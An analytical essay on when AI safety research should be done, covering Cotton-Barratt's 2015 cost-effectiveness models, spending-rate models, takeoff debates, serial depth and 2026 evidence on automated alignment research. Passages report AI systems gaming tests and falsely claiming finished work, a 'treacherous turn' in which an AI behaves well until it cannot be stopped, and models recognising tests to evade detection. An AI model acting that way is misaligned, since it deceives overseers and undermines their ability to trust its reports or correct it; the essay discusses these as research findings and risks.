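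If every term takes its lowest value, the first model gives about 0.12, which favours AI-later work by more than 8 to 1. If every term takes its highest value, it gives 153, which favours AI-soon work. The second model's results range from 0.17 to 17. These ranges exaggerate the disagreement, because the same person is unlikely to hold the most extreme view on every term. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse a definite conclusion. The probability estimates also came after a group discussion, so they weren't independent, and everyone he asked worked at the same institute.

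If AI is certain to arrive within 70 years, the median ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance that it arrives within 20. With the other medians unchanged, the first model favours AI-soon work whenever that chance is above about 6%, while the second does so only above 25%. Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts gave earlier dates. A straight line between its median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of AI gives almost 40% by 2035, enough for both models to favour AI-soon work.

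The advantage of AI-soon work depends as much on the shape of the returns as on the estimates. Cotton-Barratt admitted at the end of the report that the assumption of logarithmic returns "was doing quite a bit of work", and a moderate change to it removes the whole advantage. If the chance of success instead rises with the square root of total work, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the square root of *r*, and the tenfold difference in total work counts as only about 3.2. The first model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1, a tie between AI-soon and AI-later work. In the second model, a 10% increase in a large total becomes worth more than a 10% increase in a small one, and AI-later work comes out ahead by almost 5 to 1.

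### What Cotton-Barratt concluded

He was reluctant to take either model at face value and thought the truth lay between them. He drew four conclusions. First, neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical one in the other. Second, AI-later work was useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and people should design it for that purpose. Third, the models "weakly suggest" more focus on AI-soon. Fourth, estimating the terms more carefully would be valuable, since hardly anyone had tried.

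He also asked whether people would divide their effort well without a model. They might pay too much attention to AI-soon because they like things to be close and concrete, or too little because "people hate being wrong and looking silly". He imagined that the right probability for AI-soon was 1%. In most of the other 99% of cases, people would look back with better understanding and conclude that the chance had been practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time.

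He thought the fear of looking foolish was probably the stronger influence, so too few people would work on AI-soon. But he also thought that if AI-soon work became too large and seemed to promise that AI was about to arrive, the field might lose credibility if AI then didn't arrive, just when the more likely AI-later scenario needed attention. He thought people could guard against this, but didn't explain how.

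This part of the case depends on a guess about psychology, not on logarithmic returns. In 2015 someone could have made the opposite guess about the field, because its leading organisations had been warning about superintelligence for years.

### The probabilities seen from 2026

The AI-soon period runs until 2035, and recent progress has made AGI by then look much more likely than 18%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated it only slightly.

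Professional AI forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so valuable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

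Whether the AI-soon scenario comes true still depends partly on what counts as human-level AI. Lee (2026) compares several forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. In an October report, the investor Nathan Benaich predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. By that definition, AI-later remains the more likely scenario. But the panel answered in April and May and included superforecasters, whose past forecasts had lagged furthest behind actual progress. By the looser standard that Ord mentions, current systems may already qualify, in which case AI-soon has come true.

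Even if everyone agreed that it had, this wouldn't show that 18% was an unreasonable estimate in 2015, since events with an 18% chance happen one time in five or six. It would be weak evidence for the higher estimates. The highest ratio Cotton-Barratt collected, 1.7, implies a 63% chance of AI-soon, while the lowest implies less than 15%, so the arrival of AI within 20 years would favour the first over the second by about 4 to 1. The person who gave 1.7 may also have had poor reasons.

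Cotton-Barratt expected hindsight to make the probability of AI-soon look like zero. In 2026 the risk is that hindsight makes an early arrival look as if it had been obvious. This doesn't change the first model's conclusion, which favoured AI-soon work even at a ratio of 0.22. Hindsight matters more for the second model, which favoured AI-later by 1.5 to 1 at that ratio. With a ratio of 1.7 and the other medians unchanged, it favours AI-soon by 5 to 1.

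Progress in AI also bears on nearsightedness. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute article based on an interview with Cotton-Barratt, explained that researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for AGI to use an entirely different architecture, as it probably would. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, so researchers who bet on the technology of the time, as AI-soon work encourages, chose the right general design. That doesn't establish whether their research was useful.

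### How fast to spend

Cotton-Barratt's call for better estimates led to a larger project. The abstract published by the Future of Life Institute (2023) describes a plan to estimate nearsightedness from history, by examining past predictions about what would help with coming challenges. The project would combine this with expert opinion and existing AI forecasts. Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, also built a model of how money and people turn into progress on safety. The model suited technical research better than strategy research, whose effects are harder to measure.

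Later models addressed the more practical question of what share of their money donors should spend each year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model in which donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade.

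When a reader asked about labour instead of money, the author tried the same model with people. In this version, the field starts with 1% of the labour it needs, and recruitment brings a return of 20% a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan is to spend all effort on recruitment until 2050 and then start research. This is a more extreme version of Ord's advice, and in half of all cases AGI arrives before anyone has done any research, which is the situation that worried Cotton-Barratt. The author wasn't sure the model treated labour correctly.

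*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) builds a much more detailed model and concludes that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time they were spending at most 3%. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn interest. Research and influence add up to "preparedness", and the chance of a good outcome depends on how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives.

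Cook and Corlouer replaced Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve with an S-shaped one. On the logarithmic curve, the first units of work above the lowest plausible difficulty are the most valuable, so extra work is always attractive when a problem is neglected. On an S-shaped curve, a little preparedness achieves almost nothing, and the gains are greatest in the middle. A funder who can't reach the middle before an early AGI may do better to save for a later one. In their results, though, saving was only occasionally better when AGI was likely to come soon. For a hard safety problem, the best spending rate over the rest of the decade was about 35% a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, and about 5% if it was 2050.

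Following the best schedule usually improved the result by only 5 to 15% compared with spending just the investment income. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), found larger gains from knowing when AGI will arrive. A funder who is nearly certain that AGI is some way off, but learns that it is coming soon, does 40% better by changing plans. One who makes the opposite discovery does 20% better. Wrongly assuming that there is plenty of time is therefore the worse mistake, which supports leaning towards early scenarios when the date is uncertain.

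### Other funders

The most important criticism concerned the assumption of a single funder. One reader thought the approach was broadly right for someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget, but that someone who controls only part of it has to consider what other funders are doing and how they will respond. The problem then becomes a game, which soon gets too hard to solve as the modeller adds realistic details. The reader had previously modelled it as a simple game and reached different conclusions.

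The reader also found mistakes large enough to make the exact numbers unreliable. For instance, the value of money spent after a late warning of AGI depended on whether the model counted it in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending. He accepted the reader's point that there was more than one funder, but thought the main ones had similar enough goals for the model to treat them as one.

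This criticism applies to Cotton-Barratt's models too. In the first, extra work has no effect on what others do, and in the second it always attracts more work from others. But it can also drive others away. Suppose that for every extra dollar someone gives to AI-soon work, another donor moves 50 cents out of it because it now looks well funded. The value of the extra dollar falls by half, and the advantage of AI-soon work shrinks from 3.3 to about 1.7. If donors respond in the same way to AI-later work, the advantage stays at 3.3, although both kinds of work are worth less. A funder therefore needs to know whether others react more strongly to one kind of work than to the other, and none of the 2015 estimates cover this.

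### Leverage in short and long scenarios

In January 2026, Forethought, the research organisation that published Ord's *Broad Timelines*, returned to Cotton-Barratt's comparison in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. The paper considers three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares only their leverage, the expected impact of an effort if a given scenario comes true, and sets aside how likely each one is.

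The note accepts that the early-AGI scenario is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but it adds two considerations that Cotton-Barratt's first model left out. One is that a longer wait gives people more time to increase their resources and understanding. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10 to 25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If AI progresses more slowly once it automates research, funders may also have time to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

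Preventing a takeover may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Cotton-Barratt treated success as worth the same whenever AI arrived. The note estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The future in the 2035 scenario is also worth 55 to 90% more than in the 2045 one, in which authoritarian governments probably have more influence. The authors call their work a rough research note, and these percentages are largely guesses about world politics. The differences are also small compared with the 2015 estimates of r(L)/r(S), which ran from 1.4 to 30.

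The note's conclusion depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start at once probably have the most leverage in the shortest scenarios, because skilled people will be scarce. Funders probably have more leverage in the 2035 scenario, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should think about scenarios more than ten years away. Cotton-Barratt's formula has only one kind of "unit of work", so it gives the same result for a researcher and a donor. That distinction probably mattered less in 2015, when the whole field spent a few million dollars a year.

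Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a stronger case for saving in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about research in progress. They argue that donors could plausibly multiply their investments by 10 to 100 before or during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and should save most of their money to spend during it.

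Critics replied that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. This matters because in Cotton-Barratt's first model, which assumes logarithmic returns, the value of a donation is roughly its share of total spending. If a donor's money and everyone else's both grow tenfold, that share is unchanged and the donor gains nothing by waiting. If new donors arrive as well, waiting makes the donation less valuable. The critics also pointed out that organisations need years to grow, so money spent now creates better opportunities later. They thought a large donor should give away 30 to 50% of the budget before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% MacAskill had suggested in a draft.

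Another recent calculation puts most weight on early scenarios. A post on the blog Multiplier argues that people should plan around when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which may be before or after any given technical milestone. It takes a rough distribution of those decisions over time from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, multiplies each period's share by the leverage people have then, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

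| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The adjustment can reverse a career decision. The post considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and would be 40% more effective afterwards. The degree is worth taking if the leverage figures are ignored, but not if they are included, because the student would miss the years that count most. As in 2015, the calculation multiplies a probability by the difference that extra work makes. The post gives work before 2029 nine times as much leverage as work after 2036, while the median estimates at FHI gave AI-soon 15 times as much as AI-later. Both figures come from asking colleagues for their best guesses, and the post says its own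 may be "totally wrong".

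## Whether the work could be done in time once the design was known

Anyone who puts off safety research until the design of AGI is clear is betting that there will be enough time between when people know roughly how AGI will work and when they need a solution. If that period is thirty years, waiting in 2015 did little harm. If it is six months, any research that takes longer has to begin while the design is still unknown, however inefficient that is. Cotton-Barratt's models can't show whether there would be enough time, because they include only the total amount of work, as if a hundred people could do in a month what one person does in eight years.

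### From human level to superintelligence

Alexander argued in 2015 that there might be almost no time for the work once the design was known. He quoted the blogger Nathan Taylor, who thought most disputes about AI risk came from one disagreement about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and a hard one lasts days to months.

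Alexander's case for a hard takeoff begins with a machine as intelligent as a person. Its builders can connect it to a calculator and Wikipedia, give it more storage, and add processors until it thinks a hundred times faster. A problem that takes a person a whole day would take the machine about fifteen minutes. If it studies computer science, it can also improve its own programs.

He also argued from evolution. Suppose two hundred eyes would make a species master of the world, but 199 are no more useful than two. Evolving the first eye is hard and adding more is easy, yet evolution might take ages to reach two hundred because the steps in between bring no benefit. Alexander thought intelligence might be similar, since humans diverged from other apes too recently for evolution to have redesigned the brain from scratch. If so, a machine as clever as a rat might already contain most of what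 a superintelligence needs.

If he was right, nobody could wait for the first human-level AI and then test it thoroughly, because it would become superintelligent before they had solved the first of hundreds of problems. But people could still wait until the design appeared in weaker machines, which might happen years before any machine reached human level. Christiano could describe a plausible design in 2016, and Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. Even a week-long takeoff would now come after several years in which researchers could study systems of the same general kind.

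### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated takeoff with Yudkowsky years earlier, accepted in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) that a sudden takeoff would give society a reason to work on AI risk early. But he thought such a takeoff unlikely and saw little other reason to start early. By "foom" he meant that a small team finds a big improvement to its AI, which helps it find several more. Within hours to months, the team and its machine are better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or innovating. Nobody outside could then restrain them, so safety would depend on the AI's initial design.

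Without foom, Hanson expected people to control AI much as they control organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter too. People keep them mostly in check through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving every action or knowing the organisations' motives in detail. An AI's builders also have reasons to keep control of it, since they would otherwise lose their investment and face liability. Hanson asked why everyone else should not "mostly wait and deal with any such problems later".

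Hanson stressed that it isn't enough to believe that machines will soon become much smarter than people, or that a world of smart machines will innovate much faster than ours. One must also believe that a single small team could outrun everyone else, including similar teams. This is the weakest step in his argument. If all the leading AI companies made decades of progress in one year, no single machine would dominate the others, but the institutions Hanson relied on might still be too slow, because courts and legislatures take years to respond.

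Recent progress in mathematics has been fast without being concentrated in a single team. Binder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that in the middle of 2025 the best AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This progress took about sixteen months, which is much closer to Alexander's hard takeoff than to decades. But OpenAI had released hundreds of new results of its own in October, so no single team had pulled far ahead of the rest. Mathematics is only one field, and an unusual one, because a computer can check the answers.

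Hanson still held his view in 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses. According to the EA Forum summary *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He was objecting to large efforts by society as a whole. The field spent $6.6 million in 2016, so a reader could agree with him and still think a few dozen researchers were worth paying for.

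A reply on LessWrong, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, pointed out that someone might believe the warning signs had already appeared. It cited Christiano as someone who didn't think foom was highly likely but still found alignment urgent. Hanson was therefore wrong to treat foom as the main reason for concern, though he could still be right about foom itself.

### No fire alarm

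Hanson's plan works only if people recognise the signs and act on them. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that they would never agree on any sign. He cited a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley put groups of three students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, so Yudkowsky concluded that the alarm is useful because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He expected plenty of signs before AGI, but none that would let people act without fear of looking foolish.

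Yudkowsky's historical examples concern people who were about to succeed. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky explained that a person who doesn't see how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years off or two, and researchers outside the leading project know even less.

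At a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he also asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Yudkowsky thought that a real plan to wait would include a schedule of what work to start and how long before AGI to start it. Without a schedule, waiting becomes a habit. In MIRI's early days, people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He advised anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it even if it was bad.

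Events have supported Yudkowsky on the lack of agreement. In late 2026 people disagree even about whether AGI has already arrived. But research can start without general agreement if a few researchers and a funder are willing to act on early signs, as Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues did in 2016. Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts more against waiting for a consensus than against a private plan with a definite trigger. His examples are also one-sided, since experts have sometimes expected progress too soon. Alexander mentioned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where leading researchers allowed two months for teaching computers human language. Because experts have erred in both directions, a trigger based on their forecasts is unreliable.

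### What tests on weaker machines can show

A comment under Hanson's post gave the natural reason to wait, which is that AI systems will start small and weak, so people can learn to control them as they improve. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how this could go wrong through a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and then changes once people can no longer stop it.

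Alexander's examples show that an AI can act differently as it gains power even if its goal stays the same. An AI that wants peace and has only ordinary means might try to become Secretary-General of the United Nations and negotiate. If it had a few thousand nuclear weapons, it might use them to get peace faster. An AI that wants to cure cancer will look for medicines as long as people can switch it off, because they will support that work. Once they can't switch it off, it no longer has that reason to keep their support.

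A tester faces two problems here. A weak machine may lack the dangerous option, in which case the tester can sometimes offer it one in a simulation. A cleverer machine may have the option and decline it because it understands its position. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a machine is as likely to be treacherous as safe, and that safe machines pass every test. If treacherous machines also pass every test, a thousand passes don't change the odds. If a treacherous machine fails one test in a hundred, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a clean record becomes good evidence that a machine is safe. That calculation assumes the failures are random, and a machine that can recognise a test will fail less often during one.

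Many failures have appeared early and visibly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, report that on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Alexander had doubted that even a human-level AI could hack its own reward mechanism. Cheating a coding test is easier than that, but it is a similar kind of failure, and researchers can study it in systems they can still switch off. This supports the people who wanted to wait for real systems. But it can't show whether other failures remain hidden, and Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes to become harder to catch as the tasks get harder to check.

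### Serial depth

Even with reliable tests and a few years' warning, the research might take too long. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord called this problem serial depth and compared it to building a skyscraper. Builders can't put up one storey until the one below it is standing, so they have to start early, however many of them there are. If avoiding a danger takes a long series of new and deep ideas, research must also start early, and people will contribute less the later they join.

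Ord had doubts about how much this mattered. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, which would be a reason to start shortly before AGI rather than decades ahead. He also didn't know how to weigh the benefit against the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that making AGI safe takes ten stages of two years each, and that each stage depends on the one before. The work then takes 20 years, however many people do it. If the design becomes clear only five years before people need the solution, they will finish in time only if each stage takes six months instead of two years. Starting earlier reduces the speed-up they need.

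| Stages finished before the five-year warning | Work left at the normal pace | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 4 times |
| Four | 12 years | 2.4 times |
| Six | 8 years | 1.6 times |
| Eight | 4 years | None |

If serial depth is the main worry, it justifies a small group working on the early stages decades ahead, but not a large one. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was about the right size for this. But the table applies only if the eventual design builds on those early stages. If the design needs different foundations, the group will have saved no time.

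Yudkowsky thought the most likely reason for failure was serial depth, the number of steps that have to be done one after another. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares research on Friendly AI with AI research in general. He expected Friendly AI research to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight, whereas people could build an unfriendly AI by putting together many separate pieces. More researchers and faster computers would therefore help unfriendly AI more. He concluded that slower economic growth would be good news, because it would delay AGI and leave more time for work that no one could hurry. He would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

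One commenter counted the claims in this argument, gave none of them more than an even chance, and put the probability of the whole argument at less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that people can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, even a moon landing that has already happened. He offered odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 on the central claim, that Friendly AI involves problems that require a lot of insight and don't divide well among many people.

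Other readers disputed that claim. One observed that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks serial, and that mathematicians had explored new areas quickly as a result. Another thought that stable self-improvement was mainly a technical problem, so many talented people could be recruited to work on it, but that transferring human values to a machine was more philosophical and suited fewer people. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a separate reply, argued that economic progress should make work less parallel, which would help projects that are hard to divide among many people.

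This argument could have justified the whole early programme, but it rested on Yudkowsky's short post and its comments, and nobody in the exchange measured anything. When someone later asked on LessWrong, in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, where to find it in full, the answers were that post and an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the argument.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

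Between 2013 and 2016, writers mostly counted human labour. Karnofsky had been an exception in 2011, when he predicted that specialised AI would quickly reproduce the institute's theory. By 2026 AI systems were doing one kind of alignment research well.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of correcting ten known failings of language models, such as deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The procedure for each failing was as follows:

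1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agents whose code passed applied their methods to a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor.
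5. A separate program scored the results, and the agents read one another's scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Methods were graded on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement they achieved, (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the untrained model's score, *s* is the new score and 1 is perfect. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so if one benchmark didn't improve, the method got zero overall.

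For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failings. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

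In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failings. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

An agent that finishes an experiment in half an hour can shorten each stage of the work, which a crowd of people can't do. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not last, because the more serious failures might appear only when a machine works for days at a time, and each experiment would then take much longer. They also think safety may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

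That difference matters because AI speeds up the work on capability too. Suppose it makes safety research *a* times as fast and the approach of AGI *c* times as fast. In the example above, the 20 years of stages shrink to 20/*a* years and the five-year warning shrinks to 5/*c* years, so people finish in time only if *a*/*c* is at least 4. If AI makes both ten times as fast, they are no better off. Yudkowsky made the same kind of complaint about economic growth in 2013, and it fits AI labour better.

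### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue against leaving alignment to AI even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, and deciding what a set of experiments implies about a new model is fuzzy. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

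One such task is combining evidence. A safety assessment might rely on five results, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If the results are independent, the chance that all five mislead is one in 100,000. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect research done by AI to have more of these hidden connections, since copies of one model share training and blind spots. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that people notice.

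They admit that human researchers make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after new experiments and a new theory. Science recovers because people keep testing and revising. But a safety assessment that is too optimistic may lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

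The experiment by Chen and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, but only about crisp work. Monitors found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, though they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents also had benchmarks, which don't exist for failures that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

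This defends early human research better than the skyscraper does. Fuzzy questions need years of argument in which people can propose, refute and drop bad answers while little depends on the result. AI can produce the proposals in an afternoon, but people still need time to decide whether they believe them. This defence applies to work on what alignment means and what would count as evidence of it, but much less to work on problems whose answers a machine can check.

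### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how much AI can speed up that second kind of work. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of their papers. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Almost a third of the top 300 were resolved in the same six months. People had been resolving about 1% of those a year, so this was more than 25 years of progress at the normal rate. A fifth of the AI results were explicit counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI wasn't just disproving false conjectures.

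Binder estimates that, for nine problems with usable data, the computing needed to find the solution cost an average of only $110, although one result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, cost about $2.7 million. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that each result in OpenAI's October release of papers on 372 problems took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time. Binder's deliberately low estimate for a human mathematician is about four and a half months, the effort needed for one paper.

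These figures don't by themselves refute Yudkowsky on serial depth, because separate problems can be solved in parallel. The better evidence is that some of the results build on one another. OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results in the same release. Another paper proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie outside a wide strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. Four other papers in the release cite it, and the full Riemann hypothesis was proved less than seven weeks later. Steps that might each have taken mathematicians years followed within days or weeks.

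The comparison with alignment is limited because a safety plan needs particular problems solved, and may need several. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and results were reported for 372, or roughly 9%. That is a great success in mathematics, where solving any famous problem counts. But if a safety plan needs three specific problems solved, and each has a one-in-three chance of being solved in the time available, the chance of solving all three is about 4%, assuming they are independent.

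The other limit is that people had already posed the mathematical problems, often with great care. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that people are using up fruitful open problems faster than they can replace them. Finding good questions would then be harder than answering them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, adds that people must also understand the new ideas to use them, unless they are happy to leave that to AI as well.

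AI may learn to pose good questions too. When Chen and colleagues made their agents discard unoriginal ideas, the winning methods became more novel than the human ones, according to an AI judge. But those agents were looking for new ways to reach a target that people had set. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the hardest tasks to supervise, because nobody can quickly tell a good choice from a bad one.

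Karnofsky was therefore right that powerful tools for theory would arrive, and the theorems were probably the part of MIRI's programme that could most safely have waited. The case for starting early is stronger for work that turns a vague worry into a definite problem, as MIRI did with the suspend button. In the computer-checked proof about the zeta function, the statement of the result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, so a mathematician can easily confirm that it matches the intended result. Nobody has yet written a comparable statement of what it means for a machine to do what its operators intend.

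## Evidence from earlier attempts to prepare for distant dangers

In 2013 MIRI set out to answer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked "how on earth should we act" on the conclusion that AI might be unfriendly to humans, given how little anyone knew about AI. Turing, Shannon and Kolmogorov had developed theories that later proved useful, but their work didn't answer his question because they weren't trying to prevent a particular disaster.

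When Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, discussed the question with Aaronson, Aaronson's doubt rested on his forecast that AI was probably several centuries away. He said that a significant chance of it within a few decades would almost certainly change his view of the most pressing tasks. Muehlhauser wanted to answer a harder version of the question: if AI is fairly likely to arrive in the second half of the century, how could anyone know what to do about it so far in advance?

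Muehlhauser asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to build the strongest case for this objection from history. In emails published as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013), they examined the claim that "it's very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" with highly targeted action. Such action might have no lasting effect, miss its target or make things worse. If the claim is true, it counts against MIRI's mathematics and in favour of broader efforts, such as building better institutions for making decisions. It counts less against the field-building that Ord recommended a year later, because people can redirect recruits and money when they learn more.

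Sinick's LessWrong post of the same title, *Can we know what to do about AI?*, listed eleven possible cases of people who had predicted something ten or more years ahead and acted on the prediction (Sinick 2013). MIRI committed in advance to publishing the whole exchange, which made it harder to withhold an unwelcome result. After two months and only a few cases, MIRI released the findings to get feedback before going further, and said they didn't yet support any confident conclusion.

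### Arrhenius, Wiener and the rest

Muehlhauser and a co-author once drafted a paragraph that praised the people in three of these cases, Svante Arrhenius, Leó Szilárd and Norman Rasmussen, for reasoning usefully about the distant future. They cut it because they had no time to check the stories. Sinick checked them and found little in any of the three to support the praise.

In 1896, the Swedish scientist Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the air increased. Climate scientists still use his equation. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to be good for humanity. Most people ignored him, but if they had trusted him and burned more coal for humanitarian reasons, they would have done harm. Sinick concluded that the case should make people more doubtful about the value of predicting the far future.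 The case is especially awkward for MIRI because Arrhenius succeeded at developing a theory of how the system behaves, which is the part that most resembles MIRI's work, and would still have given bad advice.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener believed that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. He tried to get trade unions to resist it, and in 1949 he found a sympathetic listener in Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. Sinick judged Wiener naive because Wiener seemed to ignore how markets adjust, relied on one strong argument and hardly changed his mind as evidence came in.

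Wiener also warned in 1960 that people might program machines in ways that led to destructive behaviour too fast for anyone to stop. Sinick set this warning aside because it was too vague to check. It is much closer to MIRI's concerns than the forecast about jobs, and it has proved more accurate, since programmers now regularly see AI systems do what a task literally specifies without achieving its purpose. A historian who scores only the checkable predictions may therefore leave out the most useful ones.

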